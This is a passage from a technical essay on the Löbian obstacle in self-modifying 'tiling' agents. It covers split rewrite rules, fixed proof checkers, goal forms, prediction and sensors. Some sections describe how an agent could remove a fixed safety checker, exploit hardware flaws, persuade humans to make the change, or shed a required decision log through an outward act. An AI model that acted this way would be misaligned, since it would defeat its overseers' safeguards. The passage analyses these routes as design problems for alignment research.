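- If b is a rewrite, Ok(b) ↔ □(b → for every act c, if the new program does c, then Ok(c)).

The new program's acts include its own next rewrite, but nothing after that, because later acts belong to a later version.

Suppose the parent in the register example wants to rewrite itself into a version that searches for proofs faster. The new program sends a command to the registers only after its proof checker accepts a proof that the command achieves G, and it rewrites itself only after the checker accepts the other kind of proof. T can prove both facts from the text of the program, as in line 3 of the derivation, and these are all the rule requires. The parent doesn't have to infer a → G from □(a → G), so it doesn't need the soundness schema. It still cannot prove that the new version will never write 1 and 1, but it no longer has to. The new version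 can approve another in the same way, so the chain can continue forever in a single theory. Later versions may also acquire other goals, as long as their outward acts achieve G.

Although Ok appears on both sides of the second line, the rule doesn't allow everything, because the condition for outward acts doesn't refer to Ok. By Löb's theorem, the rule does allow a program that only rewrites itself and never acts on the registers, which is harmless but achieves nothing.

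The rule has to limit which acts count. Suppose it instead required proof that every outward act from now on, by any later version, will have a proof behind it. The parent would know that its successor rewrites itself only after proving this about the next version. But to conclude that the next version does behave this way, the parent would have to trust the successor's proof, which again requires the schema.

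Someone outside the chain can show by induction that the rule is safe if T is sound. If an agent makes a permitted rewrite, what it proved about the new program is true, so all the new program's acts obey the rule. The same then holds for each later version in turn. Every outward act therefore has a proof behind it and achieves G.

This argument requires more than the consistency of T. The theory U, for example, adds to PA the false axiom that PA proves 0 = 1. U contains PA, so U proves that U itself proves 0 = 1, and therefore that it proves every sentence. Hence U proves Ok(c) for every act c. An agent that used U under the split rule could rewrite itself into a program that writes 1 and 1 without checking anything. Under the original rule it would never write that pair, because U is consistent and refutes the pair by arithmetic. A designer who adopts the split rule must therefore be more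 confident in the axioms than the original rule required.

If T is sound, the same feature indirectly gives the agent a form of reflective trust. Suppose T has a short proof that a → G is provable. Then T proves that a program whose only act is a obeys the rule, so the agent may rewrite itself into that program and do a at once, without first finding the long proof of a → G.

The agent cannot improve its axioms. A new version may use a different proof checker only if T proves that whatever the new checker accepts as grounds for an outward act is already provable in T. Much the same condition applies when a user replaces Milawa's checker. Later versions can become faster and search more cleverly, but they cannot act on mathematical results that T cannot prove.

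*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* makes a similar change to the failed rule in the chocolate model, by counting how soon a program can lose. A program loses in one step if it says no to chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that says no, and so on. X now says yes to chocolate, and it accepts Y exactly when PA proves, for all n, that if X can't lose in n steps, neither can Y.

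X cannot lose in one step, because it says yes. If PA is sound, no program that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X cannot lose in two. Then no program that X accepts can lose in two steps, so X cannot lose in three, and so on. X is therefore a winner. It accepts itself and every program that PA proves to be a winner. X only has to prove that its successor is no closer to losing than X is, not that the successor is a winner. In a variant credited in the post's discussion to a correspondent, X instead requires a proof that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts no program that X would reject. At least one program passes the step-counting rule but fails this one, so the two are not equivalent.

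### Where the agent ends

In the chocolate model, the question shows whether a program is acting or choosing a successor. A real agent under the split rule needs a boundary between itself and the rest of the world, because a change to the agent has to meet a different standard from a change to anything else.

New hardware makes the distinction between outward acts and rewrites awkward. Suppose the agent buys a second computer and wants to run an improved copy of its program there. While the computer is separate, loading the program is an outward act, so the agent must prove that it leads to G, and the Löbian obstacle prevents this. Once someone connects the computer by cable, the designer may count it as part of the agent. Loading the program is then a rewrite, which the agent can approve, although the program and the machine have not changed. A tight boundary would prevent the agent from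 ever expanding onto new machines, but with a loose one, the agent could turn any building project into a rewrite by connecting the product to itself. The designer would then have to make sure that everything such a product does counts as the agent's own act, even after it is disconnected.

An agent can also change its later behaviour without any change to hardware, by making a promise or learning a fact, just as if it had edited its code. If learning counts as a rewrite, the agent needs a proof before it may observe anything, but if it doesn't, the agent can change its later behaviour a good deal without meeting the condition for rewrites.

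Demski and colleagues stipulate which acts count as self-modifying. In their formalism, each such act has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent's decisions unchanged. If a robot alters its circuits with a soldering iron, the counterpart is the robot pretending to do so. They leave out the details of the hardware, provided that it runs the software faithfully. This simplification is reasonable for their purpose, which is to show when an agent has no preference for modifying itself. The split rule depends more on the list of self-modifying acts, because the list determines how much the agent has to prove. Demski and colleagues note that a more realistic treatment would use an understanding of a self-modifying act's consequences to work out what the act changes. An agent that did this would treat a rewrite much like any other act, in line with the naturalistic principle.

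Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also object that an agent can remove a special rule for rewrites through an outward act. The condition on outward acts mentions only G. Suppose the agent can prove that it will achieve G by asking a technician to replace its program with one that simply writes 2 and 6. The request is an outward act with the required proof, so the agent may make it. The new program need not contain the special rule.

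Nothing goes wrong in this example, because the outcome is still G. But a problem arises if a designer uses the condition on rewrites to protect something that G doesn't include, such as a requirement that every later version keep a log of its decisions. The agent would respect the requirement whenever it edited its own code, but could lose it through any outward act that provably achieved G. To protect the log, the designer has to make it part of the goal. The objection therefore shows only that the split rule protects little besides G.

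### Confidence that the agent never states

Another response, from 2021, is that there was never an obstacle. An agent that acts on a proof in T already relies on T being sound. It cannot prove this in T, just as it cannot prove that its symbols correctly describe the world. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling may reason flawlessly from its own rules and still be wrong about the game. On this view, soundness is a claim about the relation between T and the world, so it belongs outside T, as a belief that the agent holds without using it as an axiom. The belief applies to any proof in T, whether the agent or a successor produced it.

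This is a fair account of how people use mathematics. It also corrects the overstatement that Löb's theorem shows relying on T to be unreasonable. But critics asked what the agent would do differently, and the proposal does not satisfactorily explain this.

If an agent believes that T is sound but its program doesn't change, it still needs a proof in T before it builds a successor, and it has no such proof. If the agent may use the belief as a premise, it is reasoning in a stronger theory, T plus the soundness of T. This is the plain stack of theories again, in which the agent cannot approve a successor like itself.

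Defenders suggested that both agents could hold the stronger theory but accept only proofs in T. This leaves open how the parent decides whether to build its successor. If the parent needs a proof in T that building it leads to G, the obstacle remains. If the parent needs to prove only that the successor accepts nothing but proofs in T, the designer has changed the rule of action, in effect to the split rule, and has to say which acts the easier condition covers.

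Weaver's distinction between approving one judgement and delegating explains why the proposal seems more convincing than it is. To let the parent accept a proof that the successor has already found, a designer could give it a rule of inference that lets it conclude φ once it has proved □φ. If T is sound, this rule adds no new theorems, because every φ that T proves to be provable is provable. The rule might be a good way to build unstated confidence into a machine. But it applies only after the parent has proved □φ, so it does not give the parent the conditional □(a → G) → (a → G), which the parent needs in advance.

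Part of the dispute was about the word "trust". Defenders argued that any definition on which an agent fails to trust itself must be faulty. Critics took trusting an agent to mean being willing to rely on it for important tasks, and argued that if an agent of a certain design cannot do this, the design is at fault. The main critic later stopped insisting on one definition. No definition can settle the matter, because the parent in the register example either builds the successor or leaves both registers at 0, whatever we call its attitude.

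Defenders also held that whether a successor will act on its reasoning as promised is a separate problem. That is true in practice, but the derivation assumes the parent has already solved this problem, since line 3 lets the parent prove from the program's text that the successor acts only on proofs.

Under the 2021 proposal, the agent would start with less than full confidence in its logic and adjust when its conclusions turn out false. Testing would soon expose a missing rule of chess, but not the false axiom of U. No matter how many PA proofs the agent checks without finding one of 0 = 1, its observations will still be compatible with that axiom.

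### A top level that never changes

A designer who is content for the agent to act only on finished proofs can place a fixed checker between the agent and the world. The checker lets an outward act through only if it comes with a correct proof in T that the act achieves G. Everything behind the checker may change without proof, because changes there cannot alter the checker's test. No agent has to approve a successor's reasoning in advance, and the designer approves the checker only once, as with Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system when its replacement mechanism stays fixed.

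This arrangement is simpler than the split rule and in one respect safer, because each act requires an actual proof, not just a proof that one exists. Even with U as its theory, the checker would never accept the pair 1 and 1.

But a fixed top level makes the agent safe to rewrite by giving up most of the delegation that the parent wanted. Building a separate machine that acts without consulting the checker is an outward act, so the agent again needs a proof that it cannot find. Every helper therefore has to send its acts through the same checker, along with complete proofs, however long they are. The agent can also never replace T with a stronger theory or correct an error in the checker.

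It also depends on the top level staying fixed, and the programs behind it may have no reason to keep it fixed. If removing the checker would help to achieve G, an agent might find an outward act that provably achieves G and also removes the checker. It could also exploit weaknesses in the hardware or persuade people to make the change. Demski and colleagues want to ensure that an AI system has no motive to remove its safeguards, whether by modifying itself or by manipulating humans. They would study which properties an agent preserves even when its designers think they have ruled out self-modification, in case the designers are wrong.

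Some researchers would fix a learning algorithm instead of a proof checker, and let the system it trains become as capable as it can. They hope the fixed part would make it easier to prove, or at least to argue, that the system will end up with desirable properties. This is closer than a proof checker to today's systems with frozen parts, but it loses the checker's main advantage, which is that it inspects each act before it happens. A learning algorithm only shapes the system that chooses the acts. The trained system might contain something that works like an agent and has its own reasons to improve or copy itself. A guarantee about what training eventually converges to would not rule this out, because a system that learns anything interesting may take far too long to converge. The designer would need a guarantee that covers the system while it is still learning, including any agents that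 arise inside it, and fixing the algorithm does not provide one.

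## Changing how the goal is stated

In the derivation, both agents have as their goal a single sentence G, which turns out true or false. Most real aims can be achieved to different degrees, and people state them with deadlines, thresholds and comparisons. A designer might therefore hope that the obstacle comes from stating the goal so crudely.

Fallenstein and Soares show that it does not. Their agent departs from its fallback action only with a proof that the alternative is worth at least as much on average. Suppose it considers an action that would leave it running a new program of the same design, with a fallback of its own. The agent can justify this if T proves two things:

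1. If the new program always took its own fallback, the result would be at least as good as the old fallback.
2. Whatever the new program observes, the action it takes will be at least as good as its own fallback.

The first is a claim about the environment, which the agent may well be able to prove. For the second, the agent can see from the new program's code that the program either takes its fallback or has a proof that its chosen action is at least as good. The agent then needs the conditional "if T proves that an action is at least as good as the new fallback, then it is". By Löb's theorem, T proves this for all observations and actions only if T also proves that every action is at least as good as the new fallback. T would then prove that the new fallback is the worst of all possible policies, which is an unwanted result.

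This argument does not use a goal that is simply met or not met, yet the agent fails at the same step as the parent in the register example. The goal assumption therefore simplifies the derivation but does not cause the obstacle. The obstacle arises with any standard if the parent has to infer that a successor meets the standard from the fact that T proves it does.

### Trusting T about one sentence only

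Restricting the soundness schema to one sentence, or a few, doesn't avoid the obstacle, because Löb's theorem applies to each sentence separately. A parent that cares about two registers doesn't need T's theorems about prime numbers, so it could ask for the soundness conditional only for "1 + 1 = 8 and 1 × 1 = 12". But T proves that conditional only if it also proves that 1 + 1 = 8.

It also does not help to join the claims about a million pairs into one long sentence so that the parent needs only one conditional. T proves that conditional only if it proves the long sentence, and therefore every claim in it.

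Narrowing the trust affects how much the parent would have to assume beyond T, and the effect depends on the logical form of the goal.

### Goals of the form "this never happens"

Let G be a Π₁ sentence, such as "the reactor never overheats" when a finite calculation can settle whether the reactor overheats at any given time. If a finite calculation can also settle whether the successor does a, then the sentence a → G, which we call F, is Π₁ too.

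1. T ⊢ ¬F → □¬F. If F is false, there is a counterexample, and T can prove that checking it would yield a proof of ¬F.
2. T ⊢ ¬F → (□F → □⊥). By the second derivability condition, proofs of F and ¬F combine into a proof of 0 = 1.
3. T ⊢ ¬□⊥ → (□F → F). This is line 2 rearranged.

So T proves that if T is consistent, then the successor's proofs about G are correct. The parent needs only the additional axiom ¬□⊥ to conclude that they are correct. This one axiom would replace the infinitely many conditionals of the soundness schema, so the designer would have less to believe. Even U, which has a false axiom, would be safe to use for the goal that the reactor never overheats.

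Gödel's second theorem implies that T cannot prove the missing sentence. No other argument could justify the same trust in T from a weaker assumption, because 0 = 1 is a Π₁ sentence, so a theory that proves that all its Π₁ theorems are true also proves its own consistency. *A classification of incompleteness statements* (Towsner and Walsh, 2025) restates Gödel's theorem in terms of this kind of trust. If a sufficiently strong theory has axioms that a program can list, and its Π₁ theorems are all true, then it cannot prove that they are all true.

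The obstacle therefore remains for "never" goals as long as both agents use T. It also arises in the register example, where the goal is even simpler than a "never" goal because computing one sum and one product settles it. Restating the goal helps when the successor's theory may differ from the parent's, as in Fallenstein's sound sequence.

### Goals of other forms

A goal such as "this will happen some day" is a Σ₁ sentence, which claims that some number has a property that a computer can check. Consistency is not enough for such goals, because an agent using U could rely on its false belief about PA when pursuing one.

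The parent needs the successor's theory to be 1-consistent, meaning that it remains consistent when we add any true Π₁ sentence. If a theory proves a false "some day" claim, the true sentence "this never happens" contradicts it, so a 1-consistent theory proves no such claim. A 1-consistent theory also proves no false Π₂ sentences. Suppose a theory proves "after every day there is a later day on which someone inspects the reactor". If that is false, then there is a day after which nobody inspects the reactor, and the true sentence saying so contradicts the theory. According to Łełyk and Walsh, for every n, a theory is n-consistent exactly when its Σₙ theorems are true, and exactly when its Πₙ₊₁ theorems are true.

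With this correspondence, a designer can look up whether a program can list an endless chain of successors for each kind of goal. For consistency, Łełyk and Walsh credit Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay, who were answering a question of Gaifman's, with a computable sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports a computable sequence for the next level up, where every Σ₁ sentence that a theory proves is true, and each theory proves this about its successor. At the level above that, the limit already described applies, and no program can list such a sequence.

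| Form of the goal | Example | What the parent must know about the successor's theory | Can a computable sequence supply this without end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (Π₁) | The reactor never overheats | It is consistent | Yes |
| Some day (Σ₁) | The reactor starts some day | It is 1-consistent | Yes |
| Again and again (Π₂) | After every day comes another inspection | It is 1-consistent | Yes |
| From some day on (Σ₂) | From some day on, the reactor never overheats | It is 2-consistent | No |

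An endless chain of theories can therefore cover "some day" goals, although Fallenstein's own sequence does not. If the theories are 1-consistent, an agent that proves that the reactor will start some day is right. However, the sequence in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* starts from an arithmetic weaker than PA, so a designer would have to check that its theories are strong enough for the agents' work.

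The negative result in the last row applies only to trust in all Σ₂ sentences at once, and a parent with one particular goal might manage with less. It also applies only to 2-consistent theories, so it does not rule out Herreshoff's guarded sequence. That sequence has full trust at every step, but its theories prove a false "some day" claim about ZF, so they are not even 1-consistent.

### Deadlines

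Adding a deadline is the simplest way to change a goal's form. "Someone presses the button some day" is Σ₁, but a finite calculation can settle "someone presses the button by noon on Friday", so consistency is again enough for trust. However, the agent must now prove more before it acts, because a proof that someone will press the button eventually is not enough.

A deadline weakens a safety goal. "The reactor does not overheat within a hundred years" is easier to prove than "the reactor never overheats", but it permits a plan under which the reactor overheats in year 101. A goal with a deadline also avoids the gap in coherent quantified belief, because the agent never has to infer "safe forever" from "safe for each number of years".

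Within one fixed theory, mentioning a time in the goal does not remove the obstacle. Suppose the parent must show that building the successor is safe for 100 steps. The parent can check the one step that building takes, and the successor will act only on a proof that its act is safe for 99 steps. The parent must still infer "the act is safe for 99 steps" from "T proves that the act is safe for 99 steps", and Löb's theorem applies to a sentence about 99 steps as to any other. Counting steps works in Tκ only because that theory has a special trust axiom.

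### The null outcome

The rule of action accepts either G or the null outcome ∅. Without ∅, the parent would have to prove that building the successor achieves G. It would need to know both that the successor's proofs are correct and that the successor will find one, which in the register example means knowing in advance that the puzzle has a provable solution. Allowing ∅ means the parent has to show only that the successor will not make a wrong move, which makes approval easier but does not remove the obstacle.

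Changing the goal from G to "G or ∅" also requires little extra trust. "The successor never acts" is a Π₁ sentence, so "G or ∅" is Π₁ whenever G is. When G is a "some day" goal, "G or ∅" counts as Π₂, and the 1-consistency that the parent already needed is still enough.

Using ∅ gives up any assurance that the successor will be useful. Fallenstein and Soares accept this. They borrow the researcher Ben Goertzel's description of safe AI, "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive", and assign its two halves to different parts of the agent. The proof requirement, with "do nothing" as the first fallback, handles "almost certainly not destructive". The suggester, which the designer chooses in the hope that its proposals will be good, handles "probably beneficial".

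"Do nothing" is a safe default only if the world stays acceptable without intervention. The registers can stay at 0 indefinitely without harm, but a reactor without an operator may overheat. In such cases the designer must find another default and show separately that it is acceptable.

### What the goal leaves out

A proof that an act achieves G establishes nothing about the act's other effects. If there is a third register that is not part of G, a successor that writes 2 and 6 in the first two registers and a random number in the third fully achieves G.

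The successor may even have a second goal, H. If T proves that an act achieves both G and H, then T also proves that it achieves G. So any way around the obstacle that lets a parent approve a successor that acts only on proofs of G also lets the parent approve one that acts only on proofs of "G and H". The parent's rule gives it no reason to refuse, even though the designer might strongly object to H.

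Such additions accumulate, because no agent in the chain can drop G or any requirement an earlier agent added. An agent that requires both G and H can approve only successors whose acts achieve both, or leave ∅, and each of those successors may add a third requirement. A successor may instead keep G as its only requirement and choose among the acts that G allows by some other preference, which can change completely from one agent to the next.

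To close the gap by adding "and nothing else changes" to G, a designer would have to specify which changes count, since writing to a register also warms the chip and uses electricity. This difficulty is separate from Löb's theorem and would remain even if T could prove its own soundness. Because of it, an endless chain of approvals preserves only what someone wrote into G, which is less than the shared purpose that the word "tiling" suggests.

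### Good enough

When payoffs come in degrees, a designer must also decide how good an act has to be. A satisficing agent accepts any act that reaches a threshold. "The average payoff is at least this much" is a single sentence, so it can replace G in the derivation, and the obstacle arises as before. The ways around it also still work, provided the sentence has a suitable logical form.

Satisficing permits bad choices when the threshold is well below what the agent could achieve. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe an agent with a threshold of 2·10¹⁵ and a plan worth 10¹⁶. The agent may carry out the plan, but it may also choose at random between it and bad ones. If the alternative is worth nothing, a one-in-five chance of the good plan is enough, because a fifth of 10¹⁶ is 2·10¹⁵. The agent may also toss a fair coin between the good plan and a disaster worth −6·10¹⁵, since the average is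 again 2·10¹⁵. It may also build a successor that does either of these things.

The damage does not compound, because every successor must reach the same threshold. The designer can reduce the slack by raising the threshold, but this requires knowing roughly what is achievable. If the threshold is above anything the agent can prove it will reach, the agent never acts.

### The best

A maximizing agent must prove that no other act would be better. For a parent choosing a successor, the other acts include building any other possible successor, so the parent must prove upper limits on what those successors would achieve.

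An example shows why this adds to the obstacle. Suppose the parent can prove that successor X will earn $20. Another design, Y, earns $30 if T proves a sentence φ, and nothing otherwise. To prove that X is the better choice, the parent must prove that T does not prove φ. As with the pair 1 and 1, a consistent T cannot prove this of any sentence, because it would then prove its own consistency. The parent therefore cannot prove that X is better than Y, even if φ is 0 = 1.

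Before, the parent needed to know that whatever T proves is true. A maximizing parent also needs to know that T does not prove certain statements. If Y searches for only a limited time, the parent can check this by running Y's whole search itself, but then it has done Y's work as well as its own.

Maximizing is easier when the highest possible payoff is known. In the register example, an agent that can prove no act pays more than $20 doesn't need to examine the alternatives to an act that pays $20. Maximizing then amounts to satisficing with the threshold set at the highest payoff. However, the null outcome no longer meets the threshold, so the parent has to prove that its successor will solve the puzzle.

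### Better than now

A meliorizing agent switches to a new plan whenever that plan is better than its current one. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a program that follows this rule. The program searches for a rewrite of itself and a proof that carrying out the rewrite immediately yields higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds both, it carries out the rewrite.

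How demanding this requirement is depends on what "as it is" leads to. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's asteroid case, if the agent compares plans with doing nothing, and doing nothing means the asteroid kills everyone, a plan that saves 1,000 people easily counts as an improvement. The agent may adopt that plan even if a longer search would have found a way to deflect the asteroid. If the first plan uses up the only rocket, the agent can no longer carry out the better one.

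Schmidhuber argues that his rule is not greedy in this way. An unchanged program continues to search, so the value of leaving it unchanged already accounts for every better rewrite it might find later. The agent would have to prove that saving 1,000 people now is worth more than continuing to look for a way to save everyone. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite that passes is the best available, relative to the machine's resources and its initial way of searching for proofs.

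But if the baseline includes the agent's own future proofs, the agent is in the same position as the maximizing parent, with itself as the rival. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such an agent cannot prove its own theory consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unmodified agent could later accept a proof of anything, and might accept one for the best possible plan. The agent cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. In a particular case, it might be able to rule this out if it knew in detail the order in which it will search, as some of the agents that choose from a list did.

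People who believe that the theory is consistent can see that the lucky inconsistency will not happen, so they can recognise an improvement that the machine has to ignore. Schmidhuber grants that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, but he overlooks this case when he adds that humans cannot do much about those either.

Fallenstein and Soares avoid the problem by measuring actions against a simple fixed fallback that does not depend on future proofs. Their agent can raise the standard by adopting new fallbacks, each of which must do at least as well as the last. It never does worse than the default it started from, but it could still settle for 1,000 people.

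### Which restatements help

Restating the goal weakens the obstacle only if it changes the goal's logical form. With a "never" goal or a deadline, a parent needs one axiom about its successor's theory instead of a schema, but a consistent theory cannot contain that axiom about itself. The designer must still give up the same-theory assumption or change the rule of action. Using a threshold, or a comparison with a fixed fallback, does not change the obstacle. Maximizing without a known ceiling makes it worse, and so does meliorizing against the agent's own future, because the parent must then prove that certain proofs do not exist.

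## Letting the parent foresee what the successor will do

Under the no-foresight assumption, the parent must reason about all the successor's possible acts at once. Without it, the Löbian obstacle disappears. Suppose the parent in the register example has the successor's complete program. The program goes through the proofs in T in a fixed order, writes the first pair it finds a proof for, and stops. The parent runs a copy that has no connection to the registers.

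1. After finitely many steps, the copy finds a proof p that writing 2 and 6 achieves G, and it outputs that pair.
2. The parent checks p line by line. With a for "the successor writes 2 and 6", this gives T ⊢ a → G.
3. The run is a finite calculation, so T also proves that the real successor will write 2 and 6 and nothing else. In particular, T ⊢ a.
4. T ⊢ G, and the parent may build the successor.

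The parent never has to infer "this pair is right" from "T proves that this pair is right", because it has the proof itself. The pair 1 and 1 also stops being a problem. In the main derivation, the parent had to show that T contains no proof in favour of that pair, which amounts to proving that T is consistent. Here it needs to know only that no such proof was found before p, which the run shows.

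Knowing what the successor will do helps the parent less if it doesn't know the successor's proof. Suppose the parent can prove that the successor will write a certain pair of enormous numbers, but has not seen the proof behind that choice. The parent then has □(a → G) for that pair, and Löb's theorem still blocks the general step to a → G. However, it has only one sentence to prove instead of infinitely many, and it can search for the proof itself. If T is sound, the search will end, but it may take as long as the successor's own search.

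### What prediction costs

The Vingean principle, named after the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, rests on this drawback. In the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares argue that an agent able to predict its smarter successors in detail would already be as smart as they are. For example, the parent that runs the copy has the answer before the real successor exists.

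Anyone with the successor's program, enough paper and enough years could work out what it will do without understanding it. But people build a successor because it is faster than its parent or has more memory, and in general nobody knows a shortcut that gives a program's output without doing about as much work as the program does. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes an exception for domains so simple and closed that we may already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses. The register puzzle is another exception, because only nine ordered pairs of whole numbers add up to 8 and the parent can try them all.

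The usual theory of rational choice leaves out the work of predicting a successor. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, Bayesian decision theory assumes logical omniscience, so an agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. For such an agent, knowing that its future self will act rationally is the same as knowing one particular optimal policy in advance. Fallenstein and Soares therefore used formal proofs to model how an agent reasons about its successor in abstract terms. They thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but saw no better formal model of this reasoning.

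Prediction takes far more computation when the successor has sensors, because its actions then depend on their readings as well as on its program. To foresee every action, the parent must work out the successor's response to every possible combination of readings. With 20 sensors that each report yes or no, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one second per combination, the parent needs about 12 days. With 30 sensors it needs about 34 years. If the 20 readings arrive one at a time and the successor acts after each, the parent must work out 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,150 responses, of which the successor will use 20.

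Twenty readings require at most about a million separate proofs. A valid proof stays valid when further facts come in, so if the first reading alone is enough to prove that an act achieves G, one proof covers all 524,288 combinations that share that reading. The full million are needed when the right act depends on all 20 readings. Real sensors can produce far more combinations than this. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

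A parent that finished the table would have nothing left to delegate, because the successor would only look up answers. Demski and colleagues make a similar objection to one of their own theorems, about an agent that chooses its responses to all observations in a single calculation. They prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if the environment rewards only outward behaviour. They find the result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so there is no second decision for it to trust. Repeating the calculation at each decision would not help, since the agent would still do no significant reasoning about its other versions. Their theorem for an agent that decides case by case comes closer to showing trust, but it still needs a premise that nearly amounts to foresight.

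### Predicting the moves and predicting the win

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, shows that people can approve a machine without predicting its acts. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make or how Kasparov would reply. Anyone who could have predicted its every move could have played as well as it did. According to Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Vingean reflection* (2016), the programmers reasoned about how it searched through possible continuations, and came to a justified but abstract belief that it was trying to win and searching effectively for ways to do so.

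In the register example, predicting the moves means knowing that the successor will write 2 and 6, while predicting the win means knowing that whatever pair it writes will be right. The parent only needs to predict the win, and the derivation shows why that is hard to do from inside T.

Deep Blue's programmers had an easier task than the parent. They did not need certainty, and Deep Blue lost the first game of the match it went on to win. They also judged the machine by their own reasoning, which was quite different from the machine's. Löb's theorem does not prevent a person from believing that a search procedure finds good moves. Deep Blue could not have formed this belief about a second Deep Blue, because it could only search and score chess positions. The parent has to form such a belief about a successor that uses the same standard of proof as the parent.

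We can also use a successor's past acts to predict its results without predicting its future acts. Arbital suggests that if the past acts had consequences we can describe compactly, we might infer that those consequences are its goal and expect similar ones in future. For example, most people who watched a machine solve a thousand register puzzles would expect it to solve the next. A parent that acts only on proofs cannot use this evidence, because past successes do not prove that the machine will solve the next puzzle.

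### Checking each proof as it arrives

Full prediction requires the successor's act and proof before the successor exists. A less demanding design requires them only just before each act, with the parent as the fixed checker between the successor and the world.

This works because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Suppose the goal is to write two whole numbers above 1 whose product is a given 600-digit number. The parent may be unable to find them, but it can multiply a proposed pair almost instantly. The successor can therefore be much more capable than the parent, search in ways the parent does not understand, and propose actions that nobody expected.

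It is less clear that the parent can justify setting up this arrangement. In the model of Fallenstein and Soares, choosing an action also means choosing the state in which the agent will face its next decision, so even an agent that leaves its code unchanged is choosing its later self as a successor. If the parent must prove in advance that running the successor with the checker leads to G or ∅, it knows only that every act that passes will have a proof in T. To conclude that those acts will be right, it again needs the soundness schema. So checking each proof avoids the obstacle only if the designer does not require the parent to justify its later decisions in advance. Dropping that requirement gives up part of the one-rule assumption.

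*Working through a small tiling result* reduces what the parent must prove in advance. In the chocolate model, it defines a program as good if the program takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in the same sense. Let X be a program that takes the chocolate and accepts exactly those programs that PA proves to be good. PA can prove from X's definition that X meets both conditions, so it proves that X is good, and X accepts itself. X has shown only that each new successor will come with a proof of goodness, not that all such proofs will be correct. A person who trusts PA can assume that they are correct and conclude that every program in the chain takes the chocolate.

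Submitting every proof to the parent slows the successor down. If the checker needs one second per proof, the successor can perform at most 86,400 actions a day, however fast it thinks. The parent must also stay switched on and within reach. A successor on Mars with a parent on Earth would wait at least six minutes for each permission, because radio signals take that long to travel there and back.

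Long proofs add to the delay. Checkers that people can trust are usually simple, and simple checkers need every small step written out. *A self-verifying theorem prover* describes Milawa, which starts from a checker called Level 1 that accepts only the most primitive steps, such as substituting a term for a variable. People can establish by ordinary mathematical discussion that this checker is sound, but its proofs of substantial theorems are very long.

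The parent might therefore want a better checker. Suppose a new checker accepts much shorter proofs and meets Milawa's condition for a replacement. When it accepts a proposal, the parent learns only □(a → G), which is not enough to act on under the original rule. A rule of inference from □φ to φ would let the parent act, but the parent cannot establish in T that the rule is harmless, so it cannot make this improvement on its own authority.

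### Acting on facts the parent could not have proved

Sensors cause a second difficulty, regardless of the number of cases. We can illustrate it by adding a dial to the register example. The two numbers must still multiply to 12. When the dial points to A, they must add up to 8, as before. When it points to B, they must add up to 7, so the right pair is 3 and 4. The parent does not know where the dial points, but the successor will have a sensor that reads it.

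T does not prove that writing 3 and 4 achieves G, because this is true only if the dial points to B. Nor does it prove that writing 2 and 6 achieves G, because this is true only if the dial points to A. Under the original rule of action, the successor would therefore never write anything. If it adds its reading of the dial to T as a new axiom, it can find the right pair, but it then reasons in a theory that the parent could not have chosen beforehand. Even if the parent could prove that T is sound, this would not show that conclusions drawn from the extra axiom are true.

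Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer two repairs. In the first, the designer includes the sensor readings in the successor's rule for acting. On a reading s, the successor may do a only if T proves that s and a together lead to G or ∅. The reading is now a premise in the sentence to be proved, and the successor's theory is T again. If the parent trusts such proofs, through one of the ways around Löb's theorem, it can conclude that the act leads to G or ∅ whatever the reading, since the premise s is true whenever s is the actual reading. The drawback is that the parent must establish its trust for every combination of readings, so each new yes-or-no sensor doubles the work. The parent again has a million cases to check, although it no longer has to predict any acts.

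Fallenstein and Soares avoid the list by treating the observation as a variable in the parent's conditional, so one argument covers all the readings, just as "every act a" covers all the acts. They also reserve a special value for the case where the boundary between agent and environment breaks down and no observation describes what happens next. But the parent must still know every possible observation in advance and have a definition of how good each action would be after each one, which is a strong requirement if the successor may build a new kind of sensor.

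The second repair handles new sensors by describing the successor's beliefs as true of its environment. The parent reasons in the set theory ZF and uses a set τ, called the territory, to encode the environment, including the successor itself. In the dial example, the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. The successor's original axioms are true in τ.
2. The successor adds "the dial points to B" to its beliefs only if the dial in τ does point to B.
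3. Logical deduction from sentences that are true in τ leads only to sentences that are true in τ.
4. So if the successor concludes that writing 3 and 4 achieves G, this is true in τ.

The argument covers any new sensor for which the parent can establish the second line, whichever readings are possible. It needs set theory because arithmetic cannot define which of its own sentences are true, whereas set theory can define truth in a structure that is a set.

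The parent needs all of ZF to trust its successor in this general way. An agent that builds the parent must also believe that ZF has a model, and each earlier agent needs a further assumption of the same kind. The number of handovers is therefore limited, as it is with the plain stack of theories. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff expected that the method behind Tκ could remove the limit, but they had not written out a proof.

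Both repairs also assume that the sensors work. The parent can learn from the successor's program how it will respond to a reading, but not whether the reading matches the dial. If the sensor sticks at B while the dial points to A, the successor will act on a flawless proof and write 3 and 4, at a cost of $1000.

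## Replacing proof with probability

Every agent described so far acts only on what it has proved. An agent that used probabilities instead would write a pair of numbers in the register example once it was about 98 per cent sure of them. Dropping the act-on-proof assumption makes the agents more realistic, and it also means that Löb's theorem no longer applies to them, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. Demski and colleagues took this to suggest that much simpler tiling results might be possible, but they note that Armstrong did not provide one.

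### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Suppose that T can express the probability P(φ) of each of its own sentences φ, and let Hφ, "φ is highly probable", mean that P(φ) ≥ 0.98. If Löb's theorem held for H, T could prove Hφ → φ only when it also proved φ. This condition fails when φ is the falsehood 0 = 1.

1. T ⊢ 0 ≠ 1.
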